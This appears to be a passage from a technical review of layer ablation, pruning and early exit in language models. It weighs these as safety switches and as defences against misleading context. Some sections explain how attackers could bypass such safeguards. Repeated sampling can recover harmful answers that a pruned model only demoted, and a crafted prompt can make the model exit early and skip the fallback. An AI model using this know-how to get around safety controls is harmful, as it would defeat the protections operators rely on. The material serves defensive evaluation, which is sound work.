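Gahtan and colleagues warn that a low effective depth doesn't mean a model leaves its layers unused. In an 80-layer version of the example above, the second layer would have a Block Influence of 0.29 and the last layer 0.006, although both added the same amount of new information. A similarity score therefore partly measures a layer's position in the stack.

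### What late layers do to the current word

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, studied how much later layers depend on each earlier one. They ran Llama-3.1-70B on ten mathematics problems, then ran it again with one layer skipped and measured how much every later layer's output changed. Skipping a layer in the first half changed later outputs considerably, while skipping one in the second half had much less effect. But the late layers mattered as much as the early ones for the model's next-word probabilities.

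In a second version, Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer only for the tokens up to a chosen point and measured the effect on the tokens after it. Skipping a layer in the second half of the network had almost no effect on those later tokens, except for a few layers at the very top. They conclude that the first half gathers information that later computations use, while the second half mostly adjusts the probabilities of the current word. They reported the largest change across all tokens and problems, so the average effect would be smaller, but the sample was small, with ten problems in one subject. Qwen3-32B was a partial exception because it used all its layers, and the early ones were less important than the late ones, although its late layers also had little effect on later tokens.

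Csordás and colleagues found that harder mathematics problems and questions needing more steps did not depend more on a model's deeper layers. Their results therefore do not suggest that switching off late layers would remove only the model's most difficult reasoning.

A small change inside the model can still reverse its answer. In the earlier example, a late layer changed the stream from (100, 0) to (100, 5), turning it by less than three degrees. Suppose this is the last layer, so no later layer uses its output, and the model then scales the vector to length one. The score for "yes" is 40 times the first number in the scaled vector, and the score for "no" is 39 times the first number plus 40 times the second. Without the layer, "yes" scores 40 and "no" scores 39, which gives "yes" a 73% chance if we count only these two words. With the layer, "yes" scores 39.95 and "no" scores 40.95, which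 gives "no" a 73% chance.

The effect of skipping a layer can then spread through the text, because each word the model generates becomes input for the next. Csordás and colleagues held the wording fixed when they measured the effect on later tokens, so their measurements don't capture this. If refusing and complying are almost equally likely at the start of a reply, skipping a late layer could change which one follows. An operator can't rule this out by showing that the layer barely changes the residual stream.

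### Self-repair

Removing a component that adds a known amount to the score of the right answer should lower the score by at least that amount, but the score often falls by less. Researchers call this self-repair, because later components seem to make up part of the loss.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied how a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model compensates for ablated layers when completing factual statements. When they ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed more to the answer. Some late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, lowered it by less. On average, the compensation was only partial. The model was trained without dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, so the compensation did not come from training with missing parts.

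Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect when they removed single attention heads from models of several families and sizes and tested them on ordinary text. They measured self-repair as the expected fall in the correct word's score minus the actual fall. If a head adds 0.5 to the score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3.

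Possibly 30% of the effect came from the final normalisation, which divides the stream by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head usually makes the stream shorter, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything left counts for more. Suppose the correct word scores 15, the removed head contributed 0.5 of that, and the smaller divisor enlarges the rest by 2%. The remaining 14.5 becomes 14.79, so the score falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5.

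Rushing and Nanda also found that self-repair varied greatly from one token to the next, even for the same head. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head. They concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the components that seem to compensate for a removed component were already counteracting it in the intact model. Suppose one neuron adds 4 to the score for "true" and a later neuron, responding to the first, subtracts 1, for a total of 3. Removing the first neuron also ends the subtraction, so the total falls to 0, a loss of 3 instead of 4. The difference of 1 looks like a repair, even though no backup has switched on.

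Ahmad and colleagues tested this by changing the signal gradually instead of deleting it. Four models had to judge whether statements were true or false. In each model, the researchers found one or two "core" neurons that carried much of the verdict. They then varied the signal in those neurons along a scale they call the dose, λ, where +1 is the normal signal, 0 is no signal and −1 is the signal for the opposite verdict. A backup that switches on after a loss should do nothing until the dose falls below some threshold, whereas a standing opposition should weaken in proportion to the dose:

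contribution = own + γ·λ

Here "own" is what the later component contributes when the dose is zero, and γ is how strongly it responds to the core. A negative γ means the component opposes the core, and Ahmad and colleagues call such a component a counterweight.

Of the 81 later components they tested, 68 had a γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those 68 were counterweights. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted the effect of intermediate doses fairly well (R² from 0.65 to 0.91). In GPT-2 small, they re-examined heads from a circuit where earlier researchers had reported backups. Seven of the ten heads the test could reach followed the rule, and all seven were counterweights.

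This is strong evidence that standing opposition accounts for much of what looked like repair, but it doesn't rule out true backups. Three of the ten heads did not fit the rule, and the main experiment covered only one task and read the answer from a single token. Ahmad and colleagues also chose components whose output vocabulary related to truth or falsehood, so the proportion of counterweights may not be typical. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the effect in their task, much less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate.

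An operator using removal as a safety switch would have to remove any true backup as well, because a backup supplies the missing behaviour. A counterweight that stops opposing the removed component doesn't supply that behaviour, though it makes the drop in performance look smaller than the component's contribution.

### What to put in place of the missing output

When an operator removes a component's output, later components still need some value in its place. Zero ablation supplies zeros, as does skipping a layer. Mean ablation supplies the component's average output over many inputs. Resample ablation supplies the component's output on a different input, usually one chosen at random.

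Ahmad and colleagues show that these replacements can have very different effects. For a given statement, let a be the neuron's normal activation and b its activation on a matching statement with the opposite verdict. Replacing the activation with v gives a dose of

λ = (a + b − 2v) / (b − a)

Suppose the activation is 9 for a true statement and 11 for its false counterpart.

| Replacement | Value | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
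|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 or 11 | +1 | +1 |
| Zero | 0 | +10 | −10 |
| Mean | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Resample, from a true statement | 9 | +1 | −1 |
| Resample, from a false statement | 11 | −1 | +1 |

In this example, only the mean removes the signal. Lower values indicate truth, so replacing the neuron's value with zero, which is far below its normal range, strengthens the signal for "true" tenfold. A resampled value either leaves the signal unchanged or reverses it. The mean doesn't always work, though. If another pair of statements gives 9.9 and 10.3, replacing both with 10 leaves half the normal signal.

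Rushing and Nanda saw such differences when they studied one head in Pythia-160M on the 2% of tokens where it helped most. Replacing the head's output with a resampled one shortened the residual stream on 90.66% of those tokens, compared with 98.75% for the mean and 100% for zeros. Zeroing another head could raise the correct word's score even where that head had been helping. But the choice of replacement made little difference for the mathematics heads of Llama-3.1-8B.

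### Consequences for a run-time switch

Zeroing a component can put a model in a state it never encountered in training. In the example above, later layers have always received a value of about 10 from the neuron, whatever the statement, and now receive 0. If the model then fails a test of dangerous knowledge, it may have lost the knowledge, or the unfamiliar input may have disrupted the later layers. An operator can check by repeating the test with the component's average output in place of zeros. If the dangerous ability returns, the first result came largely from the disruption. Zeroing can disrupt refusals in the same way, because developers usually train a model to refuse while all its parts are running.

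Removing the main component behind a behaviour may also leave in place others that contribute to it. Ahmad and colleagues found that the core neurons accounted for more than half of the models' true-or-false verdicts. But when the researchers gave those neurons the values for the opposite verdict, the models kept 43% to 47% of their original margin in favour of the right answer. This is a harsher intervention than removing the neurons. Three of the models had two core neurons. In the two models where the researchers compared the effects, changing both neurons affected later components more than changing either one, so an operator who tested them separately would underestimate their combined effect.

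Average results can also hide failures on particular prompts. Rushing and Nanda found that the same head could be important for one token and barely matter for the next, and that removing it sometimes improved the prediction. If dangerous knowledge behaves the same way, a switch that lowers the average score on a hazardous-biology test could leave some answers intact or improve them. The operator would need to examine the questions the model still answers correctly, because an attacker would look for those.

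## Task-by-task tests of what a shortened model has lost

Most of the scores in the deletion experiments came from tests with short answers. A four-option multiple-choice question takes one decision, whereas a hard mathematics problem may take thousands of tokens, each dependent on the ones before it. Researchers who gave the same shortened models both kinds of task found very different drops in performance.

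### Long reasoning with one or two layers missing

In *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) shortened two models that reason at length before answering, Qwen3-8B (36 layers) and s1.1-7B (28 layers). They used three methods: ShortGPT, deleting the deepest layers except the last, and LaCo, which merges similar layers instead of deleting them. They tested the models on AIME24 (30 problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition), MATH500 (500 competition problems) and GPQA Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions).

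As ShortGPT removed more layers from Qwen3-8B, the MMLU score declined slowly, but accuracy on AIME24 collapsed after the first deletion and was close to zero once 10% of the layers were gone.

Wang and colleagues also varied how many tokens the models could spend on thinking, from 512 to 8,192, because an intact reasoning model usually does better with more. In these runs, deleting one layer did not cause a full collapse. Averaged over the three methods, Qwen3-8B without one layer scored 35% on AIME24 with 512 thinking tokens and 45% with 8,192. Without two layers, it scored 8% and 15%. On GPQA Diamond, the model without one layer came close to the intact model or slightly beat it. The smaller s1.1-7B was more fragile, and once it had lost two layers, extra thinking did not help and sometimes hurt. Wang and colleagues also deleted each layer in turn and found that almost every one mattered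 for AIME24.

Many of the shortened models got stuck in loops. On one problem, s1.1-7B correctly found the prime number 17 and then repeated the same sentence about it until it ran out of tokens. Wang and colleagues counted a response as looping if it contained the same 30-token sequence at least ten times. For Qwen3-8B, the share of looping responses was 10% when intact, 40% after one ShortGPT deletion and 100% after two. With LaCo, the share never rose above the intact model's 10%, but reasoning still deteriorated, so loops can't explain all of the damage.

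Fine-tuning the shortened models on 1,000 or 10,000 worked solutions almost eliminated the loops but didn't restore the reasoning. The larger set helped more, but the gap to the intact model still widened as the thinking budget grew. After fine-tuning, s1.1-7B no longer repeated itself on the problem about primes, but it chose 11 instead of 17 and answered 5 instead of 110. Penalizing repeated tokens at run time didn't help either. With one layer missing, a strong penalty cut Qwen3-8B's AIME24 accuracy from 48% to 12%.

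More elaborate training recovers more of the lost performance. In *ShortOPD*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) removed whole layers holding a quarter of Qwen3-4B-Instruct's parameters. They then had the damaged model write its own answers and trained it to match the intact model's probabilities at every token, which restored about two-thirds of the original average score. In *ReCal*, Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used a similar method on Qwen3-8B after removing feed-forward neurons that held 25% of its parameters. The removal lowered accuracy on three years of AIME problems from 61.4% to 2.2%, and training raised it to 41.7%, or to 48.5% with a better choice of which neurons to remove. As with healing, a run-time switch would benefit only if it also loaded the retrained weights.

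### Why multiple-choice scores hold up

In *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies*, He, Sun and colleagues (2026) removed the feed-forward part from eight layers of Mistral-7B, which lowered its MMLU score from 62.1 to 59.1 and its GSM8K score from 48.4 to zero. Removing the attention part from eight layers instead left MMLU at 62.0 and GSM8K at 36.2.

Their explanation begins with the last step of the model's computation, which turns token scores into probabilities. A removal may change the scores only slightly, but this step can magnify the change. On a multiple-choice question, the model compares the probabilities of a few options once. When it writes an answer, it chooses each token from the whole vocabulary, and errors accumulate, as Men and colleagues suspected. Suppose each token has a 0.1% chance of being an error from which the model can't recover. A 100-token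 answer would then avoid such errors about 90% of the time, and a 5,000-token answer less than 1% of the time.

Removing a layer can damage a model's arithmetic directly, as well as causing errors that accumulate as it writes. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B 200 short arithmetic problems such as (7 + 5) − 6 and scored only the first token of each answer, before errors could accumulate. Removing a single layer near the middle of the model substantially lowered accuracy. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing layer 23 caused many more unmatched brackets in computer code. Removing any one layer usually did little harm to summaries of news articles, although Men and colleagues had seen them fail after nine layers were removed.

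Retraining didn't close the gap between tests with fixed options and tests that required writing. Shrestha and colleagues removed a quarter of Llama's layers and fine-tuned the rest on answers the intact model had written. The retrained model kept about 90% of the original score on the fixed-option tests and 63.4% on the writing tests. In another experiment, they fine-tuned all the remaining weights on GSM8K's own training problems. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 0.9% to 51.5%, compared with 79.3% for the intact model.

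A multiple-choice score isn't enough to show that a model kept its unrelated abilities after a removal. An operator who switches off components tied to virology also needs to test whether the model can still write full answers at the lengths its users need.

### Demoted answers and erased answers

A model that stops giving an answer may have lost it, or may only rank it below another. Many tests can't distinguish these cases because they use greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. Sampling can distinguish them because it draws tokens at random according to their probabilities. Suppose an answer has a probability of 20% and two others have 30% and 25%. Greedy decoding never produces the first answer, but ten samples will include it at least once 89% of the time. If the removal had cut its probability to 0.1%, ten samples would include it only about 1% of the time.

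Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Benchmark Illusion*, tested which of these happens when a model is pruned. They put the same questions to Qwen3-8B in two forms, asking it to write the answer in one and recognise it among four options in the other. Then they repeated the test after deleting half of the model's individual weights with a method called Wanda. Every layer stays in place with fewer working connections, so this isn't structural ablation. The questions were in nine languages, which gave the researchers many failures to study, since the same pruning lowered written accuracy by 1.1 percentage points in English and 21.3 in Swahili.

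To separate the two explanations, Wen and colleagues looked at questions that the intact model had got right in both forms. The pruned model could recognise but no longer write the answer to 12% of these questions in English, 39% in Swahili and 50% in Bengali. In such cases, the first token of the right answer had a median rank of 3.5 among all possible tokens, compared with 17 for questions that the intact model had already failed.

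Sampling recovered many of the missing answers. Across the languages, pruning lowered greedy accuracy from 46.9% to 37.8%, but the share of questions with at least one right answer in ten samples fell only from 57.0% to 56.3%. Ten samples recovered 59% of the pruned model's greedy failures in Swahili but only 12% in Bengali and Telugu. Smaller Qwen models also lost the ability to recognise answers, which looks more like erasure.

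These results are weaker evidence about stored knowledge than they may seem. Each prompt included a passage on the subject, so the model could often find the answer there instead of recalling it. The scoring was also strict. Asked when the Azores were discovered, the intact model answered "Around 1427" and the pruned one "the 15th century". Wen and colleagues counted the second answer as a failure, though it is only less precise, not wrong.

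In tests without such passages, Zhang and colleagues found demotion after deleting four of the 36 layers of Qwen3-4B-Instruct. They counted a problem as solved if any of up to 64 attempts was right.

| Test | Shortened model, 1 attempt | Shortened model, 64 attempts | Intact model, 1 greedy attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 49.0% | 91.2% | 88.1% |
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 17.7% | 58.6% | 89.4% |
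| HumanEval (programming) | 2.7% | 20.1% | 75.0% |

The comparison favours the shortened model, since the intact one would also have solved more problems if given 64 attempts. Even so, the shortened model could still find most of the school mathematics solutions, but not most of the programming ones.

### Pruned models that solve as many problems as before

Song and Zheng (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Pruning via Test-Time Scaling*, took repeated sampling much further, with up to 2,048 attempts per problem. They removed experts, feed-forward neurons or layers without any retraining and measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If a model has written n answers to a problem and c are correct, then

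pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With one correct answer out of four, pass@1 is 0.25 and pass@2 is 0.5. Song and Zheng average this over all problems and call the result at the largest k the model's coverage.

Two mixture-of-experts models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and GLM-4.7-Flash, averaged 100.6% and 100.4% of their original coverage across four mathematics and programming tests after losing half their experts. Their single-attempt accuracy fell to 92.8% and 75.8% of the original. With 80% of its experts removed, the Qwen model solved 235 of 272 Minerva mathematics problems, up from 226. It solved 23 problems it had previously missed and missed 14 it had previously solved, though differences in grading make the size of the gain uncertain.

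Much of the apparent contradiction between these findings and those of Wang and colleagues comes from differences in what the researchers removed. The next table shows the Qwen model's results on the 30 problems of AIME 2026.

| Removed | Right on a single attempt | Solved at least once in 2,048 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 69.6% | 96.7% |
| 30% of experts | 65.9% | 96.7% |
| 30% of feed-forward neurons | 22.2% | 83.3% |
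| 10% of layers | 48.1% | 93.3% |
| 30% of layers | 0.4% | 10.0% |

Removing experts does little harm here by either measure, but removing 30% of the layers does severe harm by both. With fewer experts, the router still sends each token to as many experts as before, so computation per token stays almost the same, whereas deleting a layer removes a processing step for every token.

*Revisiting the Effectiveness of LLM Pruning for Test-Time Scaling* (Monjur, Nahin and Chhabra, 2026) is a closer comparison because it used the same two models as Wang and colleagues and a similar procedure. Deleting one or two layers again did substantial damage. Deleting 10% or 20% of the individual weights usually kept accuracy at or above the intact model's, even though this removed more parameters.

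The choice of measure also matters when only a few layers are removed. Without 10% of its layers, the Qwen model's single-attempt accuracy fell by 21.5 points, but with multiple attempts it could still solve 28 of the 29 AIME problems it could solve before. More attempts don't always help this much. Wang and colleagues sampled up to 32 answers from Qwen3-8B with two layers removed and still found a large gap to the intact model.

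Neither explanation accounts for one remaining conflict. With about 10% of its layers deleted, Qwen3-8B scored close to zero on AIME24, while Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored 48.1% on AIME 2026, both on single attempts. The models differ in size and design, and the researchers chose the layers differently. Wang and colleagues used ShortGPT's similarity score, whereas Song and Zheng searched for the layers whose removal raised perplexity least. The choice of layers can make a large difference. When Song and Zheng removed about 4% of GLM-4.7-Flash's layers, its AIME coverage was 90% with their search and 10% when they removed layers near the end instead.

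Pruning can also harm a model's performance much more on some problems than on others. Song and Zheng calculated that if pruning made every correct answer rarer by the same factor, the Qwen model without 40% of its feed-forward neurons would solve 92.1% of the AIME problems with 2,048 attempts. It actually solved 63.3%, so correct answers to some problems had become very rare, if not lost altogether.

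### Reaching a missing answer by sampling

None of these experiments used harmful requests, but they show that a safety test based on greedy decoding could mislead, because a harmful answer that disappears from the greedy output may still appear under sampling. *Leak@k* (2025) raises the same concern about unlearning, where most evaluations still use greedy decoding. In one of its examples, sampling a single sensitive token by chance makes the sensitive tokens that follow much more likely, so the model can go on to produce the rest of the answer.

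Removing a large part of a model can greatly increase the number of attempts needed to find such an answer. With 80% of its experts gone, the Qwen model needed 1,319 attempts per problem to reach 90% of its original AIME coverage, compared with 20 when intact. That comes to about 5.9 million tokens per problem, roughly 60 times as many as before. Limiting the number of requests could therefore add protection when the model runs on a company's own servers, but not if the attacker has a copy of the pruned model.

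The attacker also has to recognise the right answer among the wrong ones. Song and Zheng could check the model's answers against an answer key. When they took the most common answer from the Qwen model with 75% of its experts removed, they got 66.7% of the AIME problems right, although the samples included a right answer for 96.7%. Instructions for something dangerous may be harder to check than a number, but an attacker with some expertise may need only a partly correct answer.

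Automatic scoring can also overstate what a damaged model can still do. On one AIME problem, the Qwen model without a quarter of its experts gave only one answer in 2,048 attempts that was scored as correct, and its derivation contained two errors that cancelled out. An operator should therefore read the rare harmful answers found in a test before deciding whether the model still has the ability.

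Sampling settings also affect the result. A higher temperature makes the choice of tokens more random. For GLM-4.7-Flash without half its experts, raising the temperature from 0.1 to 0.9 lowered single-attempt AIME accuracy from 21.2% to 15.9%, but raised the number of problems solved at least once from 26 to 28. The higher temperature would have looked safer in a test with one answer per request, even though an attacker making repeated attempts could have solved more problems.

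## Early exit with a statistical guarantee against misleading context

Leaving out layers mostly did damage in the experiments so far, but stopping early can also protect a model, because a misleading prompt has some of its influence only in the later layers. *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) uses early exit to limit this influence, with a statistical guarantee on how much the prompt can reduce accuracy on average.

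### The exit rule

An early-exit model turns the residual stream into probabilities for the possible answers after each layer, instead of only after the last one. Its confidence at layer l is the highest of these probabilities. The model stops at the first layer where

confidence(l) ≥ λ

and gives the most probable answer there. The operator chooses the threshold λ, a number between 0 and 1. If no layer reaches the threshold, the standard rule uses the last layer's answer.

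Suppose a four-layer model must label a film review as positive or negative. The review is positive, but the prompt contains several example reviews with the wrong labels. The model's probability of "positive" after layers 1 to 4 is 0.55, 0.72, 0.86 and 0.30. With a threshold of λ = 0.8, the model stops at layer 3 and answers correctly. With λ = 0.9, it never stops early, and the last layer gives the wrong answer, "negative", with a confidence of 0.70. So a higher threshold is not always safer under the standard rule.

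### Training a model to answer early

Ordinary training optimizes only the last layer's prediction, so earlier layers may give poor answers. In *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling* (CALM), Schuster, Fisch and colleagues (2022) trained every layer to predict the next token and gave later layers more weight. In a four-layer model, the weights are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. If the layers' prediction losses are 4, 3, 2.5 and 2, the training loss is 0.4 + 0.6 + 0.75 + 0.8 = 2.55, whereas ordinary training would use only the last layer's loss of 2. CALM made text generation up to about three times as fast.

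*LayerSkip* (Elhoushi, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) also trained a single output step to use the output of every layer, and randomly skipped layers during training so that the model would rely less on the late ones. The skipping rate rises with depth. In a four-layer model where the last layer's rate is 10%, the rates are 0%, 2.6%, 5.9% and 10%. At run time, the early layers draft several tokens and the remaining layers check them, which made generation 1.34 to 2.16 times as fast.

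Both methods aim to preserve the full model's answer, but a late layer can replace a good prediction with a worse one.

### Overthinking after false examples

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, gave language models up to 40 worked examples of a classification task, followed by a new item to label. The example labels were either all correct or all wrong in a consistent way, with every sports story labelled "business", for instance. The researchers read the models' predictions at each layer on 14 datasets.

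In the early layers, accuracy was similar with correct and false examples. It then diverged sharply, between layers 13 and 14 in GPT-J on all but two datasets. Accuracy kept rising with correct examples but fell with false ones. Halawi and colleagues call this decline overthinking and found it in all 11 models they tested, including three tuned to follow instructions.

They also set the output of the late layers to zero, or of the late attention heads alone. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

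| Model | Examples | Full model | Late layers off | Late heads off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | False | 37.42 | 47.72 | 47.58 |
| GPT-J | Correct | 65.54 | 64.00 | 64.46 |
| GPT2-XL | False | 41.97 | 44.63 | 46.09 |
| GPT2-XL | Correct | 54.19 | 53.68 | 54.09 |
| GPT-NeoX | False | 45.19 | 46.06 | 44.44 |
| GPT-NeoX | Correct | 61.68 | 62.15 | 60.86 |

The standard errors are about 1.5 points, so the ten-point gain for GPT-J is clear, while the changes for GPT-NeoX could be due to chance. Even without its late layers, GPT-J did 16 points worse with false examples than with correct ones, so much of the harm had already happened by layer 16.

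In GPT-J, switching off the late attention heads worked as well as switching off the late layers, which suggested that attention was the cause. Halawi and colleagues looked for heads that attend to the labels of earlier examples in the same class as the new item. They ranked the heads on a toy dataset of plants, sports and animals, then zeroed the top five, about 1% of all heads. This narrowed the accuracy gap between correct and false examples by an average of 39% across the 14 other datasets. Removing five random heads barely helped, and sometimes widened the gap. The selected heads also raised the false label's score by 6.5 more than the correct label's, while the average difference for random heads was about zero.

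This is good evidence that the choice of heads mattered, because the researchers chose them on separate data and compared them with the same number of randomly chosen heads. Zeroing the heads lowered accuracy with correct examples by only 1.3 points on average, but by as much as 6 points on a hate-speech dataset. About three-fifths of the gap remained. Halawi and colleagues suggest that they may have missed some of the components responsible, or that zeroing the heads disrupted later layers.

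### Falling back to the answer without context

A fixed removal affects every prompt, including those with useful examples. Wynn and colleagues instead let the model stop at a different layer for each question. They also change the fallback for when no layer is confident enough, so that the model discards the context (the examples or documents supplied with the question) and answers the question alone using all its layers. In the film-review example with λ = 0.9, the model would answer without the mislabelled reviews instead of accepting the last layer's "negative".

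They chose the answer without context as the baseline because developers can test it thoroughly before release, whereas they can't foresee everything users will put in a prompt. The loss for each question is

loss = error with context and early exit − error without context

where an error counts as 1 and a correct answer as 0.

| With context and early exit | Without context | Loss | Rescaled loss |
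|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 1 | 1 |
| Right | Right | 0 | 0.5 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0.5 |
| Right | Wrong | −1 | 0 |

The risk is the average loss over all questions of the kind the model will receive. A tolerance of 0.05 means that using the context may lower accuracy by at most five percentage points compared with ignoring it. CALM instead compares the early answer with the full model's answer to the same prompt, or compares the two answers' errors. If false examples have misled the full model, an early answer that repeats its mistake counts as no loss under CALM.

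### Choosing the threshold

If an operator tests many thresholds on a sample of questions and keeps one with a low average loss, it may be a bad threshold that looked good by luck. Distribution-free risk control methods account for this without assuming anything about how the data are distributed. Wynn and colleagues use the method from *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021). For each threshold, the operator assumes that the risk is above the tolerance and accepts the threshold only if the calibration data provide strong enough evidence against that assumption.

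The test needs losses between 0 and 1, but here they run from −1 to 1. Schuster and colleagues had dealt with negative losses by setting them to zero, which is called clipping. Wynn and colleagues rescale both the loss and the tolerance:

new value = (old value − a) / (b − a)

With a = −1 and b = 1, a tolerance of 0.05 becomes (0.05 + 1)/2 = 0.525. The rescaled risk is at most 0.525 exactly when the original risk is at most 0.05, so a guarantee for either also holds for the other.

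Suppose the operator tests a threshold on 2,000 questions. Compared with ignoring the context, the model gets 300 more questions right and 200 others wrong, and the remaining 1,500 are unaffected. The average loss is (200 − 300)/2,000 = −0.05, or 0.475 after rescaling. A simple formula for the p-value, which limits how likely such a low average would be if the true risk were above the tolerance, is

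p = exp(−2n · (tolerance − average)²)

With n = 2,000, this gives p = exp(−10), or about 0.00005. If the operator tests 20 thresholds and accepts a 10% chance of approving any bad one, the simplest correction requires p to be at most 0.10/20 = 0.005, so the threshold passes. With clipping, the 300 improvements count as zero, so the average loss is 0.10, twice the tolerance, and the threshold fails.

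Rescaling also weakens the test, because it halves the distance between the average and the tolerance. A rule that always ignored the context would have zero loss, yet with 1,000 questions this formula gives p = 0.29, which is too high to approve it. Wynn and colleagues use a tighter formula. An operator can adopt the rule of always ignoring the context without a test, since its risk is zero by definition.

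Before rescaling, *Fast yet Safe* (Jazbec, Timans and colleagues, 2024) gave credit for improvements by allowing negative losses for early exit. Its guarantee assumes that performance improves on average from one exit to the next. Wynn and colleagues found that their own risk often rose and fell as the threshold increased, which *Learn then Test* allows.

### Results on nine tasks

Wynn and colleagues tested the method on eight classification tasks, covering sentiment, hate speech and topics, with Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and a LayerSkip version of each. They also tested T5-Large on SQuAD v2.0, a question-answering task in which some passages contain the answer and others contain only a plausible wrong one. They used half of each classification dataset for calibration and half for testing, and the main experiments used equal numbers of helpful and misleading contexts.

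The measured risk stayed within the tolerance for every task and model. In the classification tasks, this held with anywhere from 5% to 90% misleading contexts, provided the calibration and test data had the same mix. The SQuAD result depends partly on answers written by GPT-5. The dataset has no correct answers for the questions with misleading passages, so the researchers used GPT-5 to generate up to five acceptable answers for each.

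At a tolerance of 0.05, the method ran 53% fewer layers on average than the same method with clipping, and up to 81.8% fewer on SQuAD. The reported speed-up of more than 50% is therefore relative to a more cautious version of early exit, not to the full model. The Llama models have 32 layers and could not exit before layer 16, so an early exit saves at most half of a full run. A question that triggers the fallback takes extra computation, because the model runs all its layers with the context and then again without it.

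Wynn and colleagues ruled out exits in the first half of the network because early layers often assigned very high confidence to wrong answers. When they allowed exits anywhere, no threshold let the model skip layers without losing accuracy. They chose the halfway cutoff by inspecting these models, so an operator would have to find a suitable cutoff for any other model.

On SQuAD, the model fell back to the answer without context on 3.0% of the questions with misleading passages and 0.9% of the others. In the misleading cases where it fell back, the answer without context was better 71% of the time. At a threshold of 0.5, ignoring the passage would have improved about 20% of the answers to questions with misleading passages. If the figures are comparable, the fallback improved only about a tenth of the answers it could have improved.

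The fallback is rare because it requires every token of the answer to stay below the threshold at every layer. Wynn and colleagues also tried falling back when any single token stayed below it, but then the model ignored the passage every time. The rule they chose suits short answers. If each token independently had a 50% chance of staying below the threshold, the fallback would trigger on about 3% of five-token answers and almost never on 100-token ones. Wynn and colleagues acknowledge that a long harmful response might contain only one or two confident tokens, which would be enough to prevent the fallback.

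Newer models may offer less room for early exit. In *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, Wei, Du and colleagues (2026) gave the exit rule an unrealistic advantage by basing it on how closely each layer's scores matched the last layer's. With an accuracy loss of up to about five points on MMLU, Llama-2-7B could skip 4.7% of its layers, but Llama-3-8B could skip only 0.2% and Qwen3-8B 0.1%. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B was an exception at 7.3%. These models had no extra training for early exit, and matching the last layer is the wrong goal when misleading context has made that layer's output wrong. The result matters more for helpful contexts, where an early exit could lose much of the benefit.

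### An average can hide harm

In the calibration example, using the context turned 200 of 2,000 right answers into wrong ones. The threshold still passed with a tolerance of 5%, because improvements in other answers offset the damage. Offsetting errors this way is reasonable for a quiz but less so for a hospital, where a better answer for one patient doesn't make up for a worse answer for another.

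The guarantee also doesn't cover misleading contexts as a separate group. If they make up 10% of the calibration data and lower the model's accuracy on those questions by 50 percentage points, a loss of 0.5, the overall risk is only 0.05 as long as the average loss on the other questions is zero. Wynn and colleagues found such trade-offs in their data, where some thresholds kept the benefit of correct examples but gave less protection against false ones. Clipping gave more protection, but the risk on false examples alone still sometimes exceeded the tolerance. A separate guarantee for misleading contexts would require the operator to know which contexts are misleading, but the method is meant for cases where the operator doesn't know.

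### Inputs unlike the calibration data

All these guarantees assume that future questions come from the same source as the calibration questions. In *One Size Does Not Fit All*, Kaplan (2026) measured how much the right threshold depends on the kind of question. Kaplan let Qwen2.5-1.5B exit halfway through its 28 layers and required 90% of the early-exit tokens to be among the full model's likely choices. The lowest threshold that met this requirement was 0.30 for arithmetic problems and 0.98 for explanations in Chinese. An operator who calibrated on arithmetic would therefore set the threshold far too low for explanations in Chinese.

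In selective prediction, a related method, a model answers only when its confidence passes a threshold and otherwise declines. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) reports that a threshold calibrated on easy questions, with a target error of 0.10, gave an error of 0.233 on hard ones. A threshold calibrated on hard questions was too strict, and the model declined almost all the easy ones as well.

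An operator can prepare a separate threshold for each known type of input, as *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) does, and use a cautious one for unfamiliar inputs. But the paper states that "no such guarantee is possible for unseen shifts", and for those it reports only how often the limit was exceeded in tests.

A deliberate attacker could exploit the exit rule. A context that made layer 16 confident in a wrong answer would cause the model to stop there and never reach the fallback. Early exit may help against some attacks. In a preliminary test by Halawi and colleagues, GPT-NeoX handled instructions planted in the prompt better when it stopped at layer 20 than when it ran in full. But that attack was fixed in advance rather than adapted to the exit rule. Wynn and colleagues say their method gives no strong guarantee for specific worst-case prompts and could create a false sense of security.

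### Harmful requests

The guarantee covers only the loss that the operator chooses to measure, and a poor choice can hide a serious failure. Kaplan gave three models 60 arithmetic problems that they all solved when run in full. With early exit at a threshold of 0.7, Qwen2.5-7B solved only 12. Yet 87% of its early tokens were acceptable by the usual measure, the highest share for any kind of question tested. An answer of about 200 tokens may depend on only five that contain numbers, so errors in those five hardly change the average. When the threshold was raised to 0.85, Qwen2.5-7B solved 34, but the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B improved only from 10 to 11.

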